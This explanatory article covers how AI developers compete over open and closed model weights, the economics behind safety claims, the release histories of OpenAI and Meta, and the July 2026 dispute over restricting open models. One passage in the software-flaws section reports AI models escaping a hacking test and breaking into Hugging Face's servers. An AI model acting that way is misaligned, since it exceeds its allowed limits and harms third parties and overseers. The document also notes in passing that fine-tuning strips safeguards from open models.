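# How AI developers compete over openness, safety and access to their models

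## How AI developers differ, and how to tell caution from strategy

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are companies that train the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. They compete on price and capability, especially with frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. They also disagree, often in public, about whether to publish their models, how cautious to be, and who should have access to them.

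A developer's safety posture is what it says and does about the dangers of its models. It may publish a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards it will apply at each level of dangerous capability, and system cards, which each report a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards. It may also delay a model, back a law, or give a model only to approved customers or researchers (selective release). All of these actions can protect the public, but many can also help the developer, which is why competitors and officials often call them strategy.

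### Open-weight and closed models

Open and closed models differ in who holds the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" for a model whose weights anyone may download and modify. It avoids "open source" because that term traditionally means that the training data and code are released as well, and developers mostly withhold those. The developer of a closed model also withholds the weights, and sells access through an app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model.

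A developer that keeps its weights private can charge for every use, watch for abuse, tighten the safeguards and cut off a customer. It permanently loses these powers over a model once it publishes the weights. Anyone can copy the files and, as Özcan and colleagues explain, remove the safeguards at little cost by training the model a little further on new data. The developer can then control use only through a licence, which works on ordinary businesses but does little to stop somebody determined to ignore it. When Meta published its Muse Spark Open model in October 2026, it required companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement before selling access to it, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek's licences have no such revenue limit.

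The provider of a closed model runs the machines and handles updates and security, as Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* describes, and the customer pays by usage. A company that runs an open model itself can keep sensitive data in-house, adapt the model, and often pay less at high volume. No supplier can change the model or switch it off, but the company has to manage the servers, security and legal compliance. Many firms would rather not do this work. In survey figures from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, 73 per cent of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57 per cent had adopted open models.

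The difference between open and closed models matters most to researchers. Someone studying a closed model sends it questions and reads the answers, on terms that the developer sets and can revoke. Having the weights lets a researcher look inside the model, change parts of it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same system. In the Axios article *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

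### How far open models trail

Closed models still lead open ones, but the size of the lead depends on how it is measured. In the newest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, dated 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) took the leading open models' scores on an index of general capability and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best from the United States, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until a better open model comes out; Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be larger.

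Other estimates of the lag are similar or somewhat longer. *Open-weight models*, a running list from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking skill alone, Epoch estimates a lag of six to seven months for October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed in July that the lag for that model was six months, because it probably does better on benchmarks than in practical work.

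Open models therefore lag by roughly three to seven months, with hacking towards the upper end. But that lag applies only to people who can run the best open model, and most cannot. Mozilla's suggested set-up for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no reason to exaggerate how hard they are to run.

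Some of the catching up may come from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is contentious. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this.

### What each company sells

How much a lag of a few months matters to a company depends on where its money comes from. The research firm RedMonk analysed the companies' business models in September 2026, and the Japanese news site @IT summarised the analysis in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. The table draws on that analysis, with later releases added.

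| Company | Main income | What it does with weights | What good free models mean for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Access to closed models | Keep their frontier weights; OpenAI has published lesser models | Pressure on prices |
| Nvidia | Chips | Publishes its Nemotron models | More demand for chips |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud services | Publishes some models | More demand for cloud services |
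| Google | Advertising, plus cloud services | Keeps Gemini closed, publishes Gemma | Mixed |
| Meta | Advertising | Publishes some models, keeps its best closed | Little threat to its main income |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud services | Publishes many Qwen models, limits commercial use of the largest | More cloud customers |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Paid access and services | Publish many of their models | Wide adoption, but little power to charge |

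OpenAI and Anthropic are the most exposed to competition from free models. RedMonk argues that they must sell at profitable prices and keep growing to justify valuations close to a trillion dollars, and that a free model that is nearly as good limits what they can charge. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that the newest open models could do many of the coding tasks that had taken Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. Usage had already begun to shift by June 2026, when use of the top American laboratories' systems on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, rose by two-thirds while use of the top Chinese ones tripled, according to Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. But closed providers took 96 per cent of what OpenRouter's customers spent on models between May and September 2025, according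 to a Linux Foundation count cited by Tom's Hardware. That count is old for this market, but it gives an idea of how much revenue the closed companies have to lose.

Google sells a closed model, gives away an open one, and has invested billions in Anthropic. Meta is harder to classify than its advertising income would suggest. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta keeps Muse Wonder, which is more advanced than its open-weight model, proprietary.

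Explanations for why the Chinese start-ups publish so much are partly guesswork. City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) attributes it to a belief that models create more value when others build on them. RedMonk points to state support, including a national fund of about $8 billion, and considers the finances of start-ups like DeepSeek and Moonshot even shakier than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Meta, wrote that Nvidia and Microsoft release models mostly for publicity and to get people using their technology. He wrote that "we honestly don't know why" the Chinese laboratories do it, in a post collected in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*.

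### Economic ideas behind the accusations

People who accuse an AI company of disguised self-interest usually have one of a few mechanisms in mind, most of which are decades older than the AI industry.

The simplest strategic reason for an AI developer to emphasize caution is product differentiation. A company whose product seems different from the rest can charge more for it, or keep customers who would otherwise choose on price. Volvo sold cars for decades on their safety, and its seat belts did work. An AI developer can market its carefulness to banks and hospitals in the same way, and the care may be entirely real.

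Two products are complements if a lower price for one increases sales of the other, as with sausages and hot-dog buns. AI models and chips are complements because a company that downloads Kimi K3 for free then needs dozens of chips to run it, or a cloud provider that owns them. Nvidia and Microsoft rely on open models to increase demand for chips and cloud computing, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in July 2026. Both companies signed a public letter supporting open models that month.

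Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can gain by raising its competitors' costs, even if its own costs rise too. Suppose a large restaurant backs a rule requiring every food seller to install an expensive ventilation system. The restaurant spreads the expense over hundreds of meals a day. The food van outside pays the same but sells fewer meals, so it has to raise its prices or close, and the restaurant can then charge more. The restaurant profits if it gains more from higher prices and extra customers than it spends on ventilation. A company that bears a cost may therefore still be acting strategically, so we need to compare its cost with its competitors'.

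Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the companies they regulate. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the normal case, because companies care intensely about the rules for their industry while each member of the public cares only a little. For example, established hairdressers who help write the licensing exam have an incentive to make it long, since that keeps out competitors. Axios reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, make this charge against scrutiny of open models. They argue that rules meant for safety could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" and that the country needs a national framework for evaluating new models quickly.

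Regulatory capture can happen without anyone lying. Bruce Yandle illustrated this in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983). Baptists wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same law because it would give them the Sunday market to themselves. The Baptists made the moral case for the law and the bootleggers profited from it, without the two groups ever having to meet. AI companies are a more awkward case because the moral and commercial motives may exist within the same company, or even the same person.

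Costly signals offer a way to tell caution from strategy. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked how an employer can learn which applicants are able when all of them claim to be. His answer was that an act is informative if it costs more for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. For example, suppose a warranty lets a used-car dealer charge $500 more, and repairs cost him an average of $100 on a sound car and $2,000 on a bad one. Only a dealer with a sound car profits from offering the warranty, so the offer is evidence that the car is sound. If repairs cost $100 on either car, every dealer would offer a warranty and the buyer would learn nothing from it.

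### Why benefit does not prove motive

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open models are harder to keep safe because their developers can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. This argument is convenient for a company that sells closed models, but it is correct as a description. AISI, which has no model to sell, calls the open release of a dangerous model a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026). Likewise, Nvidia profits from saying that open models are good for research, but Venkatasubramanian, speaking as a researcher, says so too.

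Developers' beliefs about openness and safety match their commercial interests for fairly ordinary reasons. Sometimes the belief comes first. People who think powerful models are dangerous tend to build companies that keep their model weights private, while people who think the danger is concentrated power tend to publish theirs. Commercial interest can also come first, because investors prefer founders whose convictions make money, and employees tend to be persuaded by arguments their salaries depend on. The two cases look the same from outside.

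When a company that sells closed models supports strict testing of open models, its support is not necessarily evidence that its concern for safety is purely strategic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. A sincere company would support the rule nine times in ten, and so would a strategic one, because the rule helps its business. Seeing the company support the rule therefore leaves the odds even. Now suppose the company gives up a year of sales in some market for the sake of safety, which a sincere company would do four times in ten and a strategic one once in ten. The odds that it is sincere rise to four to one. An action is useful evidence when one kind of company is more likely to take it than the other.

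### Four questions for each case

Four questions help identify such acts, whether a company restricts its models or campaigns for open ones.

1. Does the cautious act cost the developer anything? A warning about AI costs a press release. A delayed model costs sales, unless the company lacked the computing capacity to serve it anyway. The cost that counts is the net one, after whatever the act earns in publicity, official goodwill or customers who pay for a careful reputation. Outsiders can rarely work it out exactly. And a cheap precaution may still be sincere, since nobody is obliged to suffer for being careful.

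2. Does it fit the danger named? If a developer cites hacking, its restriction should cover the abilities that help hackers and leave poetry alone. A restriction much wider than the danger needs some other explanation, and so does one that exempts an equally dangerous product of the developer's own. The lag of open models matters here. If they reach the same hacking skill in about half a year, holding back a closed model cannot keep that skill out of circulation for long. It can buy defenders some months to repair their systems, which is how AISI describes the value of the gap, and a restriction designed around those months makes more sense than one that promises permanent safety.

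3. Does it bind the developer as well as its rivals? Equal wording is not enough. A law requiring every developer to be able to recall its models would apply to all of them and trouble only those that publish weights. That is suspicious when a closed company proposes it, though it isn't decisive: if an irrevocable release really is more dangerous, a good rule will fall harder on it.

4. Does it last when rivals do not follow? Caution is easy for a company with a comfortable lead. The informative moment comes when a competitor releases the thing that the cautious company held back. A developer that then drops its precaution may have an honest reason, because stopping alone could hand the market to somebody more careless, and it may have said so from the start. The public loses the protection either way.

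## OpenAI and Meta: moving between open and closed releases

OpenAI and Meta have each changed course on publishing model weights more than once. OpenAI withheld a language model in 2019 because it feared misuse, then published it nine months later. It kept its later language models closed for almost six years, until it released open weights again in August 2025. Meta published the weights of its best models from 2023 to 2025, withheld the weights of the next one in April 2026, and was publishing again that August.

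Such changes have two common explanations. The competitive explanation is that a developer closes its models when it leads, because people will pay for them. When it trails, it opens them, because a free model can win users that a second-rate paid one would not. The danger explanation is that a developer closes its models as they become capable of serious harm. Both can be true of the same company, but they predict different things about some of these decisions.

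### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that predicted the next word of a text. Its ability to continue a prompt for several paragraphs startled people, although even on familiar topics it produced something reasonable only about half the time. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). It also said it was not sure this was the right decision.

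In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It published larger versions of the model one at a time, with months in between to study how people used them, and gave selected researchers early access to the largest. The full model came out in November.

A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company considered it not reliable enough to use alone. However, readers in a Cornell survey rated the full model's text barely more credible than that of the next size down (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), and OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The fear may still have been justified, since the delay gave abusers less time with the full model and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat.

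Many academics in the field complained that OpenAI had no reason to withhold GPT-2 except to gain publicity by making it sound too special to share, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. Howard, who had helped develop some of the underlying methods, did not endorse the complaint. He estimated that another organisation could reproduce the model in a couple of months for about $100,000. Withholding it would therefore give the public some time to prepare, but it would shut out small organisations for longer than it would a government planning a disinformation campaign. Five other groups had reproduced the full model before OpenAI published it, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

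OpenAI gave up little by withholding GPT-2, because it was a non-profit with no model to sell. The decision brought it a great deal of press coverage, and the announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. But OpenAI also spent nine months arranging outside studies of misuse, which it had little reason to do if it only wanted attention. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the announcement. They later left to help found Anthropic, where they went on arguing for caution, so they held that belief before they had a business that profits from it.

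### GPT-4 and the reasons for secrecy

By March 2023 OpenAI had ChatGPT, billions of dollars from Microsoft, and a new structure that let investors earn a limited profit. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the new model's test scores and safety work but left out its size, hardware, training data and training method. The company attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

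Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful, and he called OpenAI's earlier openness a mistake. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had named safety as the main reason for the company's move away from openness, according to The Decoder. Sutskever's account deserves more weight, at least for the GPT-4 report, because competition was the less flattering motive to admit.

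Competition also explains the details OpenAI left out better than concern about misuse does. The number of weights in GPT-4 is useless to a scammer but very useful to a company able to spend $100 million or more on training a rival. Someone who thinks a race between laboratories is itself dangerous could still call this secrecy a safety measure, but by that standard, almost anything that slows a competitor would be one. Keeping the weights private is easier to defend on safety grounds, since it let OpenAI monitor use and add safeguards.

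The secrecy hurt outside researchers and customers. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what a model learned from to judge where it will fail, much as he would not trust a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. OpenAI did give some academic institutions access. It may also have had a legal motive for secrecy, because copyright owners were suing AI companies over training data. Sutskever said OpenAI kept its data private because it regarded data as technology, and he did not answer when Vincent asked whether the data included pirated material.

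Companies could also use openness to compete. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI published its image generator, offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open AI, according to Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*.

### DeepSeek and OpenAI's return to open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model and, by DeepSeek's account, was cheap to make. Investors had assumed that the best AI models required enormous spending on American chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day.

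Altman responded within two weeks in a question-and-answer session, covered in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, but added that some colleagues disagreed and that a new policy was not the highest priority. Asked about DeepSeek, he predicted that OpenAI would still make better models but with a smaller lead. Kevin Weil, the company's product chief, was more guarded, saying that OpenAI would think about publishing older models, according to Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only*. The Decoder reported his concern that competitors might reverse-engineer OpenAI's technology.

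In March, Altman promised an open model, and he planned to release it in July (VentureBeat, 2025). On 5 August OpenAI released two sizes of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one roughly matched o4-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI was selling at the time, and ran on a single specialised chip. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the models with few conditions.

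In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI said it was releasing the models to help organisations that could not afford closed models or wanted to keep data on their own machines, and to support safety research. It added that open models made in the United States would "help expand democratic AI rails", a phrase that brings DeepSeek to mind. The company also said that open models complement its hosted ones, and directed customers who wanted image input or built-in tools to its paid service.

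OpenAI gave away little that it needed when it released its open model. Goldman (2025) noted in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company was keeping its most valuable intellectual property private. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which replaced o4-mini in ChatGPT.

OpenAI also tested the danger of releasing the weights more directly than it had with GPT-2. Its staff trained the larger model on biology and hacking data, as an attacker might, until it no longer refused harmful requests in those fields. OpenAI reported that even then the model did not reach the "high" level of capability in its safety framework. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method. The test fits the danger well because people who download the weights can do the same training themselves. But OpenAI designed the test, set the threshold and decided whether the model had passed.

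Competitive pressure from DeepSeek may have made openness more attractive to OpenAI, but it did not force the company to release weights. Anthropic, another American company, faced the same competition and published none.

### Llama and Meta's case for openness

Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023, and the weights soon leaked. That July it published Llama 2 for commercial use, under a licence with two unusual limits. Any company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. The licence counted users at the time of release, so this limit applied to companies already that large, such as Google, but not to a start-up that passed 700 million later. The licence also barred anyone from using Llama's outputs to improve a language model outside the Llama family.

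The two terms kept Meta's largest competitors from using the model freely and made it harder for others to build rival models from its outputs, but they did little for safety. With Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta relaxed the ban on training other models on Llama's outputs, though developers who distributed a model trained this way had to begin its name with "Llama". The licence also prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models.

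In "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" (2024), an essay published with Llama 3.1, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that releasing models openly would not undercut Meta's revenue as it would OpenAI's, because Meta's business does not depend on selling access to them. He also expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run. Open models would keep Meta from depending on a competitor's closed model, a risk he took seriously because Meta had spent years building apps under Apple's rules. On safety, he argued that more people could inspect an open model, and that large institutions could use their greater computing power to counter small groups that misused such models.

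Most of this is the economics of complements, and Zuckerberg stated the commercial motive openly. In April 2024 he had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing its models if they gained some new ability that made release irresponsible.

Meta was not always this careful about safety. It published Llama 4 in April 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, as Özcan and colleagues point out. The model also performed worse than expected.

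### Muse: closed in April, open in August

Zuckerberg sounded more cautious about open releases in July 2025, as Meta was building a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Citing risks from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), he said Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with its weights closed. Axios reported that week that Meta planned to release closed versions first, for safety and competitive reasons, and open ones later. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

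Meta was behind some competitors when it kept Muse Spark closed. The model did well on some health and image tests but fell short in coding and agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps), according to *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article. FlowVideo AI's *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins* (2026) placed it fourth on a general index, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

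However, Meta had begun to sell access to its models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta undercut competitors with Muse Spark 1.1, and that Zuckerberg complained that other laboratories charged "very high margins". For version 1.2, Meta offered a second, much lower price to customers who let it train future models on their data, according to DataNorth AI's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*. Advertising still pays for most of what Meta does, so Zuckerberg's 2024 argument remains broadly true, but Meta now has some model revenue that releasing weights for free could reduce.

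On 10 August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that it has 30 billion weights and an Apache 2.0 licence, so the limits in Meta's earlier Llama licences don't apply to it. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

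Zuckerberg explained Meta's return to open releases in a 6,500-word essay. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models should become the best in the world (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). He opposed restrictions on foreign open models and asked Washington to remove obstacles for American ones. He explained the gap in releases by saying that Meta could resume now that the new group was running, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. He also said that Meta's independent board, rather than he, would approve the safety criteria for releases.

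Nolan suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. One supporter of openness told Chan and Ortutay (2026) that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even fully open ones, and that he hoped for as much competition as possible.

In October Meta published Muse Spark Open with a $20 million revenue limit and kept Muse Wonder closed. Glimmer, which was less valuable, had no revenue limit.

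### Which explanation fits the dates

The table compares each decision with the two explanations.

| Decision | Close when leading, open when trailing | Close as danger grows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2, February 2019 | Partly: it led, but had no model to sell | Yes |
| OpenAI publishes GPT-2, November 2019 | Yes: others had caught up | Yes: it had seen little misuse |
| OpenAI says little about GPT-4, March 2023 | Yes | Partly: Sutskever ranked safety lower |
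| Meta publishes Llama, 2023 to 2025 | Yes | Poorly: the models kept getting more capable |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, August 2025 | Partly: its lead had shrunk, but it still led | Partly: the model passed OpenAI's tests |
| Meta closes Muse Spark, April 2026 | No: it trailed | Yes, given Zuckerberg's 2025 warning |
| Meta publishes Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Yes | Yes: the model was small |
| Meta publishes Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Yes | Poorly, unless its tests found little risk |

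The release of gpt-oss is hard to reconcile with the explanation that OpenAI withheld its models because they were dangerous. Sutskever predicted in 2023 that within a few years everyone would see that publishing powerful models was unwise. Two years later OpenAI published gpt-oss, which beat GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on a health benchmark. The company could reasonably answer that it had learned to measure danger better, and that one more open model adds little risk when similar ones are already freely available. By that reasoning, the decision to publish depends on what competitors have released as well as on what the model can do.

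Muse Spark is the main case that the competitive explanation doesn't fit, because Meta closed it while behind its competitors. Concern about danger could explain that decision, but Meta promised to open a later version only four months afterwards. The need to get the new group running, which Zuckerberg mentioned, may explain the timing better than either competition or concern about danger.

A modified competitive explanation, in which companies sell their best model and publish those they lose little by giving away, fits more of the record. OpenAI published gpt-oss just before releasing the better GPT-5, and Meta published Muse Spark Open but not Muse Wonder. During the Llama years Meta sold hardly any access to models, so it gave up little revenue by publishing its best. But a careful developer would produce the same pattern, since the most valuable model is usually the most dangerous one.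 To separate the motives, we need cases in which a company withholds something it could not have sold anyway. GPT-2 comes closest, and fear of misuse explains that decision better than competition does, though OpenAI may also have wanted publicity.

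## The July 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

OpenAI and Meta had decided how open to make each of their own models, but in July 2026 American AI companies argued about government restrictions that would apply to everyone. The dispute followed a Chinese start-up's release of an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Within eleven days, much of the industry had signed a letter defending open weights, Anthropic had declined to sign it, and Dario Amodei had explained why. Nearly everyone involved had money at stake, but the two sides addressed many of the same questions in writing, so we can compare their arguments directly.

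### From Kimi K3 to the two letters

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to Fortune (2026). The company said the model rivalled the top products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the release rattled investors, much as DeepSeek's R1 had eighteen months earlier. Chinese open models had usually been cheaper than American ones but clearly worse, and K3 narrowed the difference in quality.

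OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile promoting cheaper models to customers who did not need the best. On 24 July Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which it described as close to its Fable 5 model at half the price. The New York Times report in The Indian Express presents this as a response to Chinese competition. Anthropic could not have built the model in the eight days after K3 appeared, however, so K3 itself can have affected only the price or the timing.

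By 20 July, officials in the Trump administration were considering how to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings among the options. People with knowledge of the discussions told The New York Times that officials would more likely deal with Chinese models individually, on national security grounds, than ban them all. Many of the companies that protested were therefore opposing a ban that was not especially likely.

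OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying at the same time. Five people close to the discussions told the newspaper that both companies had raised concerns with regulators about Chinese open models. Three people said that executives and investors wanted tighter restrictions on these models, citing safety, national security and the global economy. All these sources were anonymous, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. But OpenAI had publicly called in June for mandatory security evaluations of new models, overseen by government agencies. Its spokesperson told Axios that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", within a national framework that it had not yet spelled out.

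Start-ups protested first, on 22 July, when the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump and other officials asking them not to cut off Chinese open models. AI Central counts 179 companies behind the appeal, and HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* names the investor Y Combinator and the privacy software company Proton among them. The signatories argued that companies unable to afford closed models needed the open ones to stay in business.

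Much larger companies published their own open letter on 24 July. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, which sells data software to governments and businesses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. The start-ups had explicitly asked for access to Chinese models, but this letter doesn't mention China. That probably made signing easier for companies that wanted Washington to support American open models but didn't want to defend Moonshot.

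OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign the open letter at first. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that they had the most to gain from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August. A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270, including Amazon and SpaceX.

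Anthropic did not sign. Critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. It could do this while keeping the model secret. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights could make this worse, but that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

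### Where the two sides agree

The table compares the letter with Amodei's reply.

| Issue | Nvidia's letter | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Open weights create rivalry among developers, cloud providers and application makers, and lower costs | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
| Customer control | Customers can keep their data, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier | Agrees |
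| Attack and defence | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and more people can find and fix faults | The opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology |
| Distillation | A normal technique; targeted laws and contracts should deal with unlawful copying | Agrees on targeted measures, and wants a crackdown on industrial-scale copying |
| Testing | More evaluation with shared tools, and no premature restrictions | Mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |

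The two sides agree on more than their public dispute suggested. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also acknowledges that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, though he says this was never his goal.

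The agreement on distillation may be limited. The signatories warn against treating a common research method as theft, while Amodei worries about large operations that help a rival state catch up. A law could satisfy both in principle, but someone would still have to decide which copying is unlawful.

Testing divides them more sharply, because a test that applies equally to everyone could still prevent some open releases. Suppose two equally capable models could both help someone make a biological weapon. Only the closed model's developer could control its use after release, so a sensible examiner would test the open model without its safeguards. The closed model might then pass and the open one fail. Amodei can therefore sincerely oppose a ban on open weights and still support a rule that would keep the most capable open models off the market. Whether such a rule is fair depends on whether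 the danger is real, which he says testing should decide.

Amodei acknowledges that the testing he proposes would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. If it did not, an American law would bind Meta and Nvidia while Moonshot kept publishing its models, and anyone looking for a dangerous model could download a Chinese one. Amodei thinks limited cooperation may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too. Unilateral measures can do less, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk, though only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

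### Software flaws: attackers and defenders

The signatories' argument about defenders mainly concerns computer security. If criminals use advanced AI to find flaws in software, the people protecting that software need similarly capable AI to find the flaws first.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai to help defend his company. OpenAI's executives took the incident as proof that AI can be dangerous even in a closed environment and needs regulation. The incident also supports the signatories' claim that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't foresee. But it is a single case and doesn't show how often open models help attackers.

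Defenders have some advantages with software. A company can run a model over its own code before releasing it, and usually knows the code better than an intruder does. Once it fixes a flaw, it can send the fix to millions of computers within hours. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, or one computer whose owner has not installed the fix. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017. Two months later, the attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, many of which had not installed the fix.

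The balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends on how quickly defenders act as well as on who has the model. Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders with access to the closed models a few months to fix weaknesses. An open model then gives the same capabilities to attackers, but also to small organisations that could not afford the closed model or were refused access to it. These effects support delaying open releases more than preventing them.

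The signatories also compare open models to open-source software, which they say has shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. The comparison works for some faults. If a researcher finds that a model writes insecure code, the developer can publish a better version, and honest users will want it. The comparison works less well for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with an attack will keep the old version precisely because it lacks protection.

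### Biology: a slower defence

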